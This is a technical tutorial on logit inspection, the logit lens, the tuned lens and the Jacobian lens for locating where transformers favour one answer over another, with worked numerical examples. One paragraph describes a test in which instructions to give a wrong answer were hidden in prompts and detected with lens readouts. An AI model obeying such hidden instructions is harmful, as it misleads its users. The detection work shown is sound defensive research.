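# Logit inspection and attention modification: locating where language models decide between candidate answers

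## How a language model scores candidate answers

Logit inspection and attention modification are techniques for studying how a language model arrives at the next word. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by the computations its parts perform. In logit inspection, a researcher takes a vector from the middle of the network and converts it into scores for the possible next words. In attention modification, the researcher changes one or more of the numbers that set how strongly one place in the text draws on another, then checks whether the answer changes. Researchers use the two techniques together to locate the point in the network where one answer starts to score higher than another.

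Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, combined the two on prompts of this kind:

> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

The two competing continuations are "Apple", which is true, and "Google", which is false but was just stated in the prompt. Most of the work used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the test set contained only facts that the model completes correctly when the false statement is absent. So the true answer is available somewhere in the network, yet on most of these prompts the model gives the false one. Finding where "Google" starts to score higher than "Apple" requires knowing what parts the network has and how they produce a score.

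### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model splits text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token in the prompt, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. In GPT-2 small, each vector contains 768 numbers.

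This vector is the starting value of a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the total the residual stream, and most later work on the inside of language models has taken over the name. There is one stream per token position. The network consists of layers stacked on one another (12 in GPT-2 small), and each layer adds two vectors to the stream at every position, one from an attention block and one from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, block:

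$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$. The attention block computes $a^{l}$ from $x^{l-1}$, and the MLP block then computes $m^{l}$ from $x^{l-1} + a^{l}$. Researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output back. Blocks can only add to the stream, but a block can cancel an earlier block's output by adding the negative of that output. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this.

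Attention is the only route by which information passes from one position to another. Each attention block contains several heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each head has four matrices of its own. Take a head at position $i$. Its query matrix turns the stream at $i$ into a query vector $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, its key matrix produces a key $k_j$ and its value matrix a value $v_j$. The head compares the query with each key and turns the results into attention weights:

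$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{ij'}}}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors (64 in GPT-2 small). The second formula is the softmax, which converts any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, and its output matrix $W_O$ brings the mixture back to the width of the stream:

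$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j$$

The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal mask. It limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. In the example, the final "by" can use information from "Google", but "Google" cannot use information from the second "iPhone", which comes later.

Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which position a head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it writes. A head at the final "by" might put 80% of its attention weight on "Google" and write a vector that raises the score of "Google", lowers it, or affects neither company's score. The attention weight alone doesn't show which of these the head does.

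The attention block's output $a^{l}$ is the sum of its heads' outputs. Standard code computes this sum in one step by concatenating the heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one piece per head and multiplying each head's result by its piece gives the separate outputs, which add up to the same $a^{l}$.

An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Its output at the final "by" therefore depends only on what the stream already contains there.

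Before every block, and once more at the end, comes layer normalisation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give it as

$$\mathrm{norm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. It keeps the numbers in a range that makes training stable. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant without the subtraction of the mean.

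After the last layer $L$, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the normalised stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{L})$$

These scores are called logits. Each row of $W_U$ belongs to one token, so the logit of "Apple" is the dot product of the final state with the row for "Apple". The model computes logits at every position in the prompt, as Lincroft and colleagues note, so it predicts what follows each token. Only the prediction at the last position adds new text.

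In the example, the model can reach an answer by copying from the prompt or by recalling a stored fact. When it copies, attention heads at the last position put a high weight on an earlier token and write a vector that raises that token's logit. When it recalls a fact, the answer comes from associations in the trained weights. Ortu and colleagues adopt an account of recall from earlier studies, in which MLP blocks in early layers add a subject's attributes to the stream at the subject's position, and later attention blocks carry the fitting attribute to the last position.

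### Why it matters that the stream is a sum

Apply the update rule from the first layer to the last and the final state becomes

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^{l} + m^{l}\right)$$

In GPT-2 small, the final residual stream is the sum of 25 vectors: the embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Splitting the attention outputs by head gives 157 vectors. Multiplying a matrix by a sum is the same as multiplying it by each term and adding the products, so, ignoring normalisation for now, each logit is a sum of 157 numbers, each from a known component. Ferrando and colleagues write the logits in this form.

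Logit inspection relies on that fact. The state after layer 6 is the final state without the terms from the last six layers. It has the same dimension as the final state, so one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix to get logits. The same works for the output of a single head. Experiments must show how meaningful the logits from an early layer are.

Attention modification also uses a sum, this time inside the head, where the formula for $h_i$ has one term per earlier position. If a researcher multiplies the weight $A_{ij}$ by five after the softmax, the term for position $j$ grows fivefold, while the head's other terms and the other heads in the layer stay the same. The first effect of the edit is therefore known and local. It adds four extra copies of one vector to the stream at position $i$. The effect on later blocks can only be found by running the rest of the model.

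One complication is the final normalisation, whose $\sigma$ depends on the entire vector, so no component's share is fully independent of the others. The usual remedy is to hold $\sigma$ at the value it had in the actual run. Normalisation is then a linear map plus a constant, and the split into shares is exact for that run. It divides every share by the same positive number, which doesn't change their relative sizes.

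The other is that some recent models no longer have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a design named manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which strengthens the ordinary residual connection. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, give its update rule. The state is now a matrix $X^{l}$ of several parallel streams, and

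$$X^{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,X^{l} + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F\!\left(H_{\text{pre}}\,X^{l}\right)$$

where $F$ is the layer's computation, $H_{\text{pre}}$ merges the streams into one input for it, and $H_{\text{post}}$ distributes the output among them. The trouble for a simple accounting lies in $H_{\text{res}}$, a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each sum to one. It remixes the streams at every layer, so a vector written early reaches the end only after passing through all the later mixing matrices. One could still follow it there with the matrices frozen, but it is no longer a plain term in a sum. Peng and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly. They had to train their own model, with 781 million parameters, because nobody had released one of this type for study. GPT-2 has the plain form, and so do most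 of the models on which researchers have tried these tools.

### From logits to odds

A logit on its own says little. The model turns logits into probabilities with the same softmax that appears in the attention heads, this time over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Add a constant $c$ to every logit. Each exponential picks up a factor $e^{c}$, in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and the factor cancels:

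$$\frac{e^{z_t + c}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{c}\sum_{v} e^{z_v}} = p_t$$

The probabilities do not move. A logit of 15 for "Google" is therefore neither high nor low until one knows the others, and a component that raises all logits equally has done nothing. What survives the cancellation is the difference between two logits. Dividing one candidate's probability by the other's removes the denominator altogether:

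$$\frac{p_{\text{Google}}}{p_{\text{Apple}}} = e^{\,z_{\text{Google}} - z_{\text{Apple}}}$$

The exponent is the margin, which many papers call the logit difference. A positive margin favours "Google", a negative one favours "Apple", and at 0 the two are equally likely. Each one-unit increase in the margin multiplies the odds in favour of "Google" by $e \approx 2.72$. At a margin of 1, the odds are about 2.72 to 1, so "Google" has 73% of the two tokens' combined probability and "Apple" has 27%. At 3, the odds are about 20 to 1 and the split is 95% to 5%.

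That constancy is the main reason to work with margins rather than probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) argue that logits and their differences are the natural unit for a transformer, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a margin but not to a probability. They note that increasing a logit by 2 may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or forty, depending on the starting point. If all other logits stay the same, the increase multiplies the token's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by 7.4. A token at 0.2% rises to about 1.5%, while a token at 15% rises to about 57%. If a different component caused each increase, a researcher measuring probabilities would find the second component's effect about thirty times as large as the first's, though both added 2 to a logit.

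The margin ignores the other 50,000 or so tokens. If "Google" and "Apple" together have 1% of the probability, a margin of 3 still gives odds of 20 to 1 between them, but the model will most likely print something else. For this reason *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, looks at both probabilities and logits. Probabilities show how likely the candidates are compared with the rest of the vocabulary. Logits can show that a component pushes an answer down, whereas after the softmax it may look the same as one that does nothing. A margin can also grow either because "Google" went up or because "Apple" went down, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

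The choice of measure can change which part of the prompt looks more important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a test on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The experimenters added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt, restored MLP activations from the undisturbed run at one position at a time, and recorded how far the right answer recovered. The subject's last token mattered 1.74 times as much as its middle tokens when recovery was measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as much when it was measured by logit difference.

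### Three meanings of "where"

A transformer scores "Apple" and "Google" by adding up many contributions to each, and one total ends up larger. No single step chooses between them. The question of where the model decides can mean at least three things, each of which may have a different answer.

"Where" a model decides can mean a layer, a token position or a component. The layer is the one at which "Google" takes the lead at the last position. The token position can be either the one that holds the information or the one where the scores come out, so one should say which is meant. "Google" is in the middle of the prompt, at what is called the attribute position, while the prediction comes from the final "by". A component is an attention block, MLP block or head whose output changes the margin. A head is tied to more than one place, since it belongs to a layer, reads from some positions and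 writes to another.

The lead can change at a layer other than the one that affects the margin most. Suppose the embedding contributes nothing to the margin and three successive blocks contribute −2, +1.5 and +1. The running margin after each block is −2, −0.5 and +0.5. "Google" takes the lead at the third block, but the second block contributed more in its favour, and the first had the largest effect, in favour of "Apple". Reporting only the crossover point would omit the two blocks with larger effects.

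The number of places to search also depends on what counts as a place. On a 20-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 240 combinations of layer and position. At the last position it has 156 components, counting each head and each MLP block. It has 30,240 attention weights, since each of the 144 heads has 210 permitted pairs of positions. Ortu and colleagues therefore searched first by layer and position, then by block, then by head. They edited individual attention weights only after narrowing the search to a few heads.

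## The logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest form of logit inspection. It takes the residual stream after some layer and treats it as though it were the final one, applying the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix. At layer $l$ and position $i$ the readout is

$$z_i^{l} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x_i^{l})$$

which gives one logit per vocabulary token. After the last layer this is just the model's output. For earlier layers, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, define the readout by what it leaves out. Dropping the position index, the model's real output is

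$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(a^{k} + m^{k}\right)\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. The readout at layer 6 is therefore the prediction that would come out if every later block wrote nothing.

Northeastern's *Week 1*, teaching material from a university course on interpretability, uses the example prompt "Miles Davis plays the". From lower to higher layers, the top token changes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet".

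To compare "Apple" and "Google" in the iPhone prompt, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the model once on the whole prompt and store the residual stream after each layer at the final "by". In GPT-2 small, this gives 12 vectors of 768 numbers.
2. Apply the final normalisation to each stored vector, using that vector's own mean and standard deviation and the model's learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
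3. Multiply each result by $W_U$, which gives about 50,000 logits per layer.
4. Pick out the logits of "Google" and "Apple" and subtract the second from the first.

None of this requires training or changes the model's run. The margin at the last layer must equal the margin in the model's output, so comparing the two is a convenient way to check the code.

### A small example

Suppose a model has four layers, a residual stream of two numbers, and three tokens in its vocabulary. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (3, 0) for "Apple", (0, 3) for "Google" and (−1, −1) for "the". The model normalises each state by dividing it by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2}$, without subtracting the mean, because ordinary layer normalisation would turn almost every two-number state into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Let $\gamma$ be all ones and $\beta$ all zeros.

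| Layer | State | Root mean square | Normalised state | "Apple" | "Google" | "the" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1.00, −1.00) | −3.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | (7, 1) | 5 | (1.40, 0.20) | 4.2 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −3.6 |
| 3 | (17, 7) | 13 | (1.31, 0.54) | 3.9 | 1.6 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| 4 | (17, 31) | 25 | (0.68, 1.24) | 2.0 | 3.7 | −1.9 | 1.7 |

After layer 1, "Apple" and "Google" tie, and "the" has about 99% of the probability. "Apple" then leads with 97% after layer 2 and 91% after layer 3. "Google" overtakes it at layer 4 and ends with 84%.

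The logit of "Apple" falls from 3.9 to 2.0 at layer 4, even though the first entry of the state stays at 17. The layer added (0, 24), which made the state as a whole larger, so the 17 is now divided by 25 instead of 13. Layer 3 added (10, 6), which favours "Apple", yet the margin moved towards "Google". A change in the margin from one layer to the next therefore doesn't reliably measure what the layer added.

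Leaving out the normalisation would not fix this. The margins would then be 0, −18, −30 and 42, and "Apple" would appear to extend its lead at layer 3, where the normalised readout has that lead shrinking. (The formula in Northeastern's course material omits the normalisation, so anyone who copies it literally will get numbers of this second kind.)

### The first results on GPT-2

Belrose and colleagues credit the logit lens to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. The post used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per state. Nostalgebraist fed the model part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract and printed the top token of the readout at each layer and position.

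The tokens made sense surprisingly early. The first few layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. Better guesses followed, and the late layers mostly refined them. After "GPT-3, an", some intermediate layers gave "enormous" or "massive". After "aut", the readout first favoured "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it started with "million" and ended with a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion". The readout approaches the model's final prediction, which may be wrong.

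The top token is a crude summary, so nostalgebraist also tracked the rank of the model's final first choice at each layer. That token was usually near the top by the middle of the network. A third comparison used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. By this measure, the readout resembled the input token until the first layer, where it abruptly moved closer to the final output. It then approached that output fairly smoothly.

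One test in nostalgebraist's post concerns copying. The text contained the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, first in a sentence about the state of matter and then in a sentence about other uses of the word. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the position that makes the prediction, the logit lens showed almost no sign of the word until late, and it reached the top of the readout only in the last few layers. The word must have been recoverable from the earlier position all along, or no attention head could have copied it.

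Readers of the post questioned whether the input vanished after layer 1, and an added section compared each layer with the input instead of the output. The jump was still there, but much smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, well above chance, and the first "plasma" was very well preserved.

A further edit, in May 2021, linked to tests on models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, an open family in the style of GPT-3. Here the results were worse. According to Belrose and colleagues, nostalgebraist found that the plain logit lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo and tried a variant that keeps the model's last layer:

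$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(x^{l} + F_L(x^{l})\big)$$

where $F_L(x^{l})$ is everything the last layer would add if it received $x^{l}$ as its input. The variant helped some models a great deal but only partly rescued GPT-Neo.

### Why a middle state is readable at all

The transformer architecture does not guarantee that applying the unembedding matrix to a state from the middle of the network gives meaningful logits. In the small example, suppose layer 3 stored its state with the two entries swapped, as (7, 17), and layer 4 swapped them back in addition to its usual computation. The final answer would be the same, but the logit lens at layer 3 would put "Google" ahead by 2.3 instead of "Apple".

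Real models could do this, but nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 mostly does not. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information stays in the same coordinates unless a block moves it. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors several small changes over one large one. The penalty is 2 for two changes of size 1, but 4 for a single change of size 2.

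The first reason is the stronger one. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) report that the GPT-Neo and OPT models were trained with a weight decay of 0.1, and say they did not know the setting for GPT-2. The logit lens does badly on GPT-Neo and the smallest OPT model, among others, so weight decay alone can't keep middle states readable.

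Belrose and colleagues tested whether layers refine a prediction step by step. In Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, they compared each layer's update with the gradient of the prediction loss, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly against the gradient on at least 95% of the samples. The cosine similarity was small, never exceeding 0.05 in magnitude, but for random vectors of the same dimension it rarely exceeded 0.0006.

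They also deleted the layers one at a time. Removing the first layer severely damaged the model's predictions, while removing any other single layer had little effect. If layer 20 had stored its output in a format that only layer 21 could decode, removing layer 21 should have caused severe damage too.

This shows that neighbouring layers use similar coordinates, but not that layer 5 uses the same coordinates as the output. Belrose and colleagues compared how the entries of the state vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B. The similarity fell steadily with the distance between layers, and it often dropped sharply at the last layer. This gradual drift fits the readouts seen in practice, which are sensible in late layers and doubtful in early ones.

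Skipping the later layers causes a second mismatch. If those layers add roughly the same large vector to every state, the final normalisation and unembedding matrix will have adapted to it during training, but an intermediate state lacks that vector. The tuned lens, a trained correction, supplies the missing average vector and a change of coordinates.

### Four ways to read the result

From each readout a researcher can take a candidate's logit, its probability, its rank in the vocabulary, or the margin between two candidates.

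Rank is the most robust of these measures, because adding a constant to all logits or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change their order. But rank omits the size of the gaps between logits. A small rise in a token's logit may move it from rank 5,000 to rank 50 if thousands of tokens have similar logits, while moving from second place to first may then take a much larger rise.

In the first row of the table, the margin is 0 because "Apple" and "Google" tie, and only their probabilities, under 1% each, show that neither is a likely answer at that layer. But the probability of "Google" can fall between two layers just because a third token's logit rose.

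The margin is the log odds between the two candidates at every layer, but before the last layer these are odds in the readout, a distribution the model never samples from. A margin of 2 at layer 5 means that "Google" is 7.4 times as probable as "Apple" in that layer's readout, not that the model will output "Google" 7.4 times as often.

Raw logits are the hardest to compare across layers because the length of the residual stream changes with depth. StefanHex and TurnTrout measured this length in a range of models and found that in the 48-layer GPT-2 it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, almost a fivefold increase overall. In GPT-2 small the growth rate increased with depth, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the length fell over part of the network. StefanHex and TurnTrout favour the explanation that normalisation makes it hard for a block to cancel old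 information exactly, but easier to outweigh it by writing new information at a larger scale.

The final normalisation removes the overall length of the stream vector, so logits from a lens that includes it don't grow just because the vector does. But it also causes the dilution shown in the small example. A vector added to the stream at layer 5 of the large GPT-2, and left unchanged by later blocks, would count for about a fifth as much in the readout at layer 41 as at layer 5. A falling logit for "Apple" can therefore mean that later blocks added vectors that lower it, or only that they added a lot that was unrelated to "Apple".

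The normalisation also has a bias. Write $w_t$ for the row of $W_U$ that belongs to token $t$, and the readout splits into two parts:

$$z_t^{l} = w_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x^{l} - \mu^{l}}{\sigma^{l}}\right) + w_t \cdot \beta$$

The last term contains neither $l$ nor $x$, so it gives each token the same bonus or penalty at every layer and for every prompt. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that in GPT-2 the bonus goes to common words. They ran four sizes of GPT-2 on 5,000 texts and measured the KL divergence between the average prediction and the word frequencies in the training data. It was 0.14 at all four sizes. Removing $\beta$ raised it to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and 0.34 in GPT-2 medium, but only to 0.17 in the two larger models.

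A readout from layer 2 of GPT-2 small therefore already includes a strong bias towards frequent words, which the model applies only once, after layer 12. Some of the common words in early readouts may appear because of this bias. This is much less of a concern for the larger versions of GPT-2.

### What a logit of 15 means

Many researchers load models through TransformerLens, a library for recording and altering internal states. The library can change the unembedding matrix when it loads a model. The documentation of its older loader, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, lists centring of this matrix as on by default. Centring subtracts the average row of $W_U$ from every row, so each logit becomes its original value minus the mean logit over the vocabulary.

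In the small example, the logits after layer 4 are 2.04 for "Apple", 3.72 for "Google" and −1.92 for "the", with a mean of 1.28. Centring subtracts this mean, giving 0.76, 2.44 and −3.20. The margin between "Google" and "Apple" is still 1.68, and the probabilities don't change. With a centred matrix, a logit of 15 for "Google" is 15 above the average over all tokens, whereas with the original matrix the same prediction could appear as 15, 3 or −90.

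The default has since changed. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new loader on 17 April 2026 that leaves the original weights unchanged. The older loader remains available, and the TransformerLens migration guide gives a compatibility command that restores the old processing in the new loader. Two researchers using the same model and prompt can therefore correctly report different logits. A paper that plots raw logits should name the loader and its settings.

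The plain logit lens gives the same probabilities and margins with the original weights as with TransformerLens' old processing, as long as one applies the full final normalisation, because none of the processing steps changes the model's predictions. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the old processing for logit-lens work because it says the original weights lead to wrong attributions, which is too strong for the plain logit lens. The warning does apply when someone multiplies a state by the original unembedding matrix without first applying $\gamma$. The old processing merges $\gamma$ into that matrix, so the results differ.

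### Where the readout fails

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, even in GPT-2. In the 2020 post, some of the first readouts were sensible guesses, but others were words unrelated to the text, such as "Garland". In other models, the readouts stay unreadable for far more layers. Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even when they kept the last layer in.

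The logit lens fails in a different way on BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, and OPT-125M, the smallest of a family from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token of the readout is often the input token. At the final "by" of the iPhone prompt, such a readout would rank "by" as the most likely next token. The state at a position has to hold information about the token there, since later heads may use it, and in these models the unembedding matrix evidently reads out that information. A high logit for "Google" at the attribute position, where "Google" appears in the prompt, may therefore reflect only the input token.

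The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens regardless of the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the readout of GPT-Neo-2.7B over a large body of text and compared it with the average of the model's final predictions. The two averages would match if the lens were unbiased. At most layers they differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, so the readout typically understates the probability of tokens in the final output by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

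For this reason Belrose and colleagues object to describing the sequence of readouts as a model updating its beliefs. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a predictable direction, but these readouts do, because the favoured tokens lose probability on average by the last layer, whatever the text contains.

The same doubt applies to Wendler and colleagues' (2024) finding that, when models translate from French to Chinese, the logit lens produces English words at the middle layers. This could mean that the models translate through English. Northeastern's course material raises another possibility, that an unembedding matrix trained mostly on English text projects almost any vector onto English tokens. Readouts alone can't settle which explanation is right. One would have to change the intermediate state and see whether the Chinese output changes with it.

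The logit lens is also limited when an answer is longer than one token, because each readout scores only the next token. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the logit lens at the end of the prompt scores only the first. The other three are scored at later positions, after the model has produced the beginning of the word. Many words can start with the same token, so a high score for the first token doesn't necessarily mean that the model is about to answer "Colosseum".

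### What the margin cancels

Subtracting one candidate's logit from the other's removes some of these problems. With the bias written out, the margin at layer $l$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^{l}}\,(w_{\text{Google}} - w_{\text{Apple}}) \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (x^{l} - \mu^{l})\big) + (w_{\text{Google}} - w_{\text{Apple}}) \cdot \beta$$

Subtracting one candidate's logit from the other cancels anything that raises all logits equally, so it doesn't matter whether the software centred the unembedding matrix. The difference also leaves out any third token that dominates the readout, such as an echoed "by", so the margin can look clean even when the full readout is visibly broken.

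The factor $1/\sigma^{l}$ remains. It changes the size of the first term but not its sign, so the dilution affects margins as much as single logits. The second term also remains. If "Apple" is the more frequent word and $\beta$ favours it, this term gives "Apple" an advantage at every layer, including those where the state contains nothing about phones. Because the term is constant across layers, it cancels when one compares margins between layers, but it still affects the layer at which the margin crosses zero, which is usually what one wants to find.

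The mismatch between a layer and the unembedding matrix can bias the lens toward certain words regardless of the prompt. This bias varies by layer, and neither kind of subtraction removes it, but testing unrelated prompts can expose it. If "Google" leads "Apple" at layer 5 by as much on prompts about rivers as on the iPhone prompt, the lead has nothing to do with the iPhone. Testing many pairs of candidates, with each word sometimes the true answer and sometimes the false one, also averages out part of the bias.

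If both candidates begin with the same token, they share a row of $W_U$, so the margin is zero at every layer and cannot distinguish them. Researchers avoid this by choosing candidates whose first tokens differ.

Subtraction also doesn't help when a layer stores the answer in different coordinates from those the unembedding matrix uses. The margin may then be near zero even though the state contains enough information to distinguish "Apple" from "Google", or it may have the wrong sign, as with the swapped entries in the small example. A late crossover in the logit lens can therefore mean that the evidence for "Google" arrived late, or that it was present earlier but not yet in the coordinates the unembedding matrix uses.

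## The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens misreads any state that stores information in different coordinates from the output's. Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, convert the state before reading it. Researchers train the tuned lens's conversion to reproduce the model's final prediction. They calculate the Jacobian lens's conversion from the model's derivatives, which measure how small changes in a middle-layer state affect later final-layer states. The two lenses can rank different candidates higher on the same prompt.

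### Training a correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to correct the two mismatches that mislead the logit lens. A matrix $A_l$ converts the coordinates of layer $l$ into those of the last layer, and a constant vector $b_l$ stands in for what the later blocks write on average:

$$z^{l}_{\text{tuned}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l\,x^{l} + b_l)$$

The tuned lens learns a separate affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant) for each layer, while $W_U$ and the rest of the model stay fixed. In GPT-2 small, each map has 590,592 parameters. Learning a new unembedding matrix instead would require about 38 million per layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that this trained more slowly and often ended up worse.

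The training target is the model's own output. Let $p$ be the model's final distribution at some position and $q^{l}$ the distribution from the lens. Training looks for the $A_l$ and $b_l$ that minimise the average KL divergence between them:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{v \in V} p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q^{l}_v}\right]$$

Using $p$ as the target doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned, which it could do if the target were the actual next word in the text. Training starts from the identity matrix, so the lens begins as a logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards.

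Belrose and colleagues judged the tuned lens mainly by perplexity, which measures how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. Guessing among 20 equally likely tokens gives a perplexity of 20. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. It also produced sensible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens had mostly failed, and was much less biased towards particular tokens.

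A lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on neighbouring layers with a modest loss. The loss was larger where the states of the two layers varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78), as one would expect if the coordinates change gradually from layer to layer. Lenses also worked on a fine-tuned version of the model they were trained on. On ordinary text from Vicuna 13B, the chat version of LLaMA 13B, the affine maps trained on LLaMA were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than maps trained on Vicuna itself.

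How much the correction matters depends on the use. In one test, Belrose and colleagues hid an instruction to print a wrong answer inside multiple-choice prompts for Pythia 12B. They recorded the log probability of each candidate answer at every layer and ran a standard outlier detector on these values. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the tuned lens scored 1.00 at separating altered from normal prompts, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance. The logit lens scored 0.61, but a method that used one middle layer and no lens also scored 1.00. On another task, MNLI, both lenses scored 1.00. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can stand in for closed ones, replaced its logit lens with a tuned lens and found no sign that the choice affected its results, though it ran this check with a single random seed.

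### Testing what the tuned lens relies on

A lens with trained parameters might pick up patterns in the state that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a procedure they call causal basis extraction:

1. Choose a direction in the residual stream and erase it, by setting the state's component along that direction to its average over many texts.
2. Measure the KL divergence between the lens's readouts before and after the erasure. This is the direction's influence on the lens.
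3. Search for the direction with the largest influence, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.
4. Erase each of these directions in the model's actual states, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the model's output moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, and even directions with very little influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

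Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens's readout and the model's output change in the same way, which can't be determined from effect sizes alone. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions, replaced the state's components along them with those from another text, and compared the change in the readout with the change in the output. The two changes agreed more at deeper layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

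These experiments support the part of the tuned lens's readout that depends on the state $x^{l}$. They can't test the constant $b_l$, because erasing a direction changes $x^{l}$ but not $b_l$.

### Averaging derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They work at Anthropic and ran their main tests on its Claude models. The J-lens is not trained against the model's output.

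Take the state $x_j^{l}$ at position $j$ and increase one of its entries by a tiny amount. After the remaining layers have run, the final state at $j$ will have shifted slightly, and so may the final states at later positions, since attention heads there can read from $j$. The Jacobian $\partial x_i^{L} / \partial x_j^{l}$ is the table of all these rates of change for one pair of positions. In GPT-2 small it has 768 rows and 768 columns. Gurnee and colleagues average it over prompts, over positions $j$, and over all positions $i$ from $j$ onwards:

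$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\; j,\; i \ge j}\left[\frac{\partial x_i^{L}}{\partial x_j^{l}}\right]$$

The readout then uses this one matrix in place of all the later layers:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,x^{l})\big)$$

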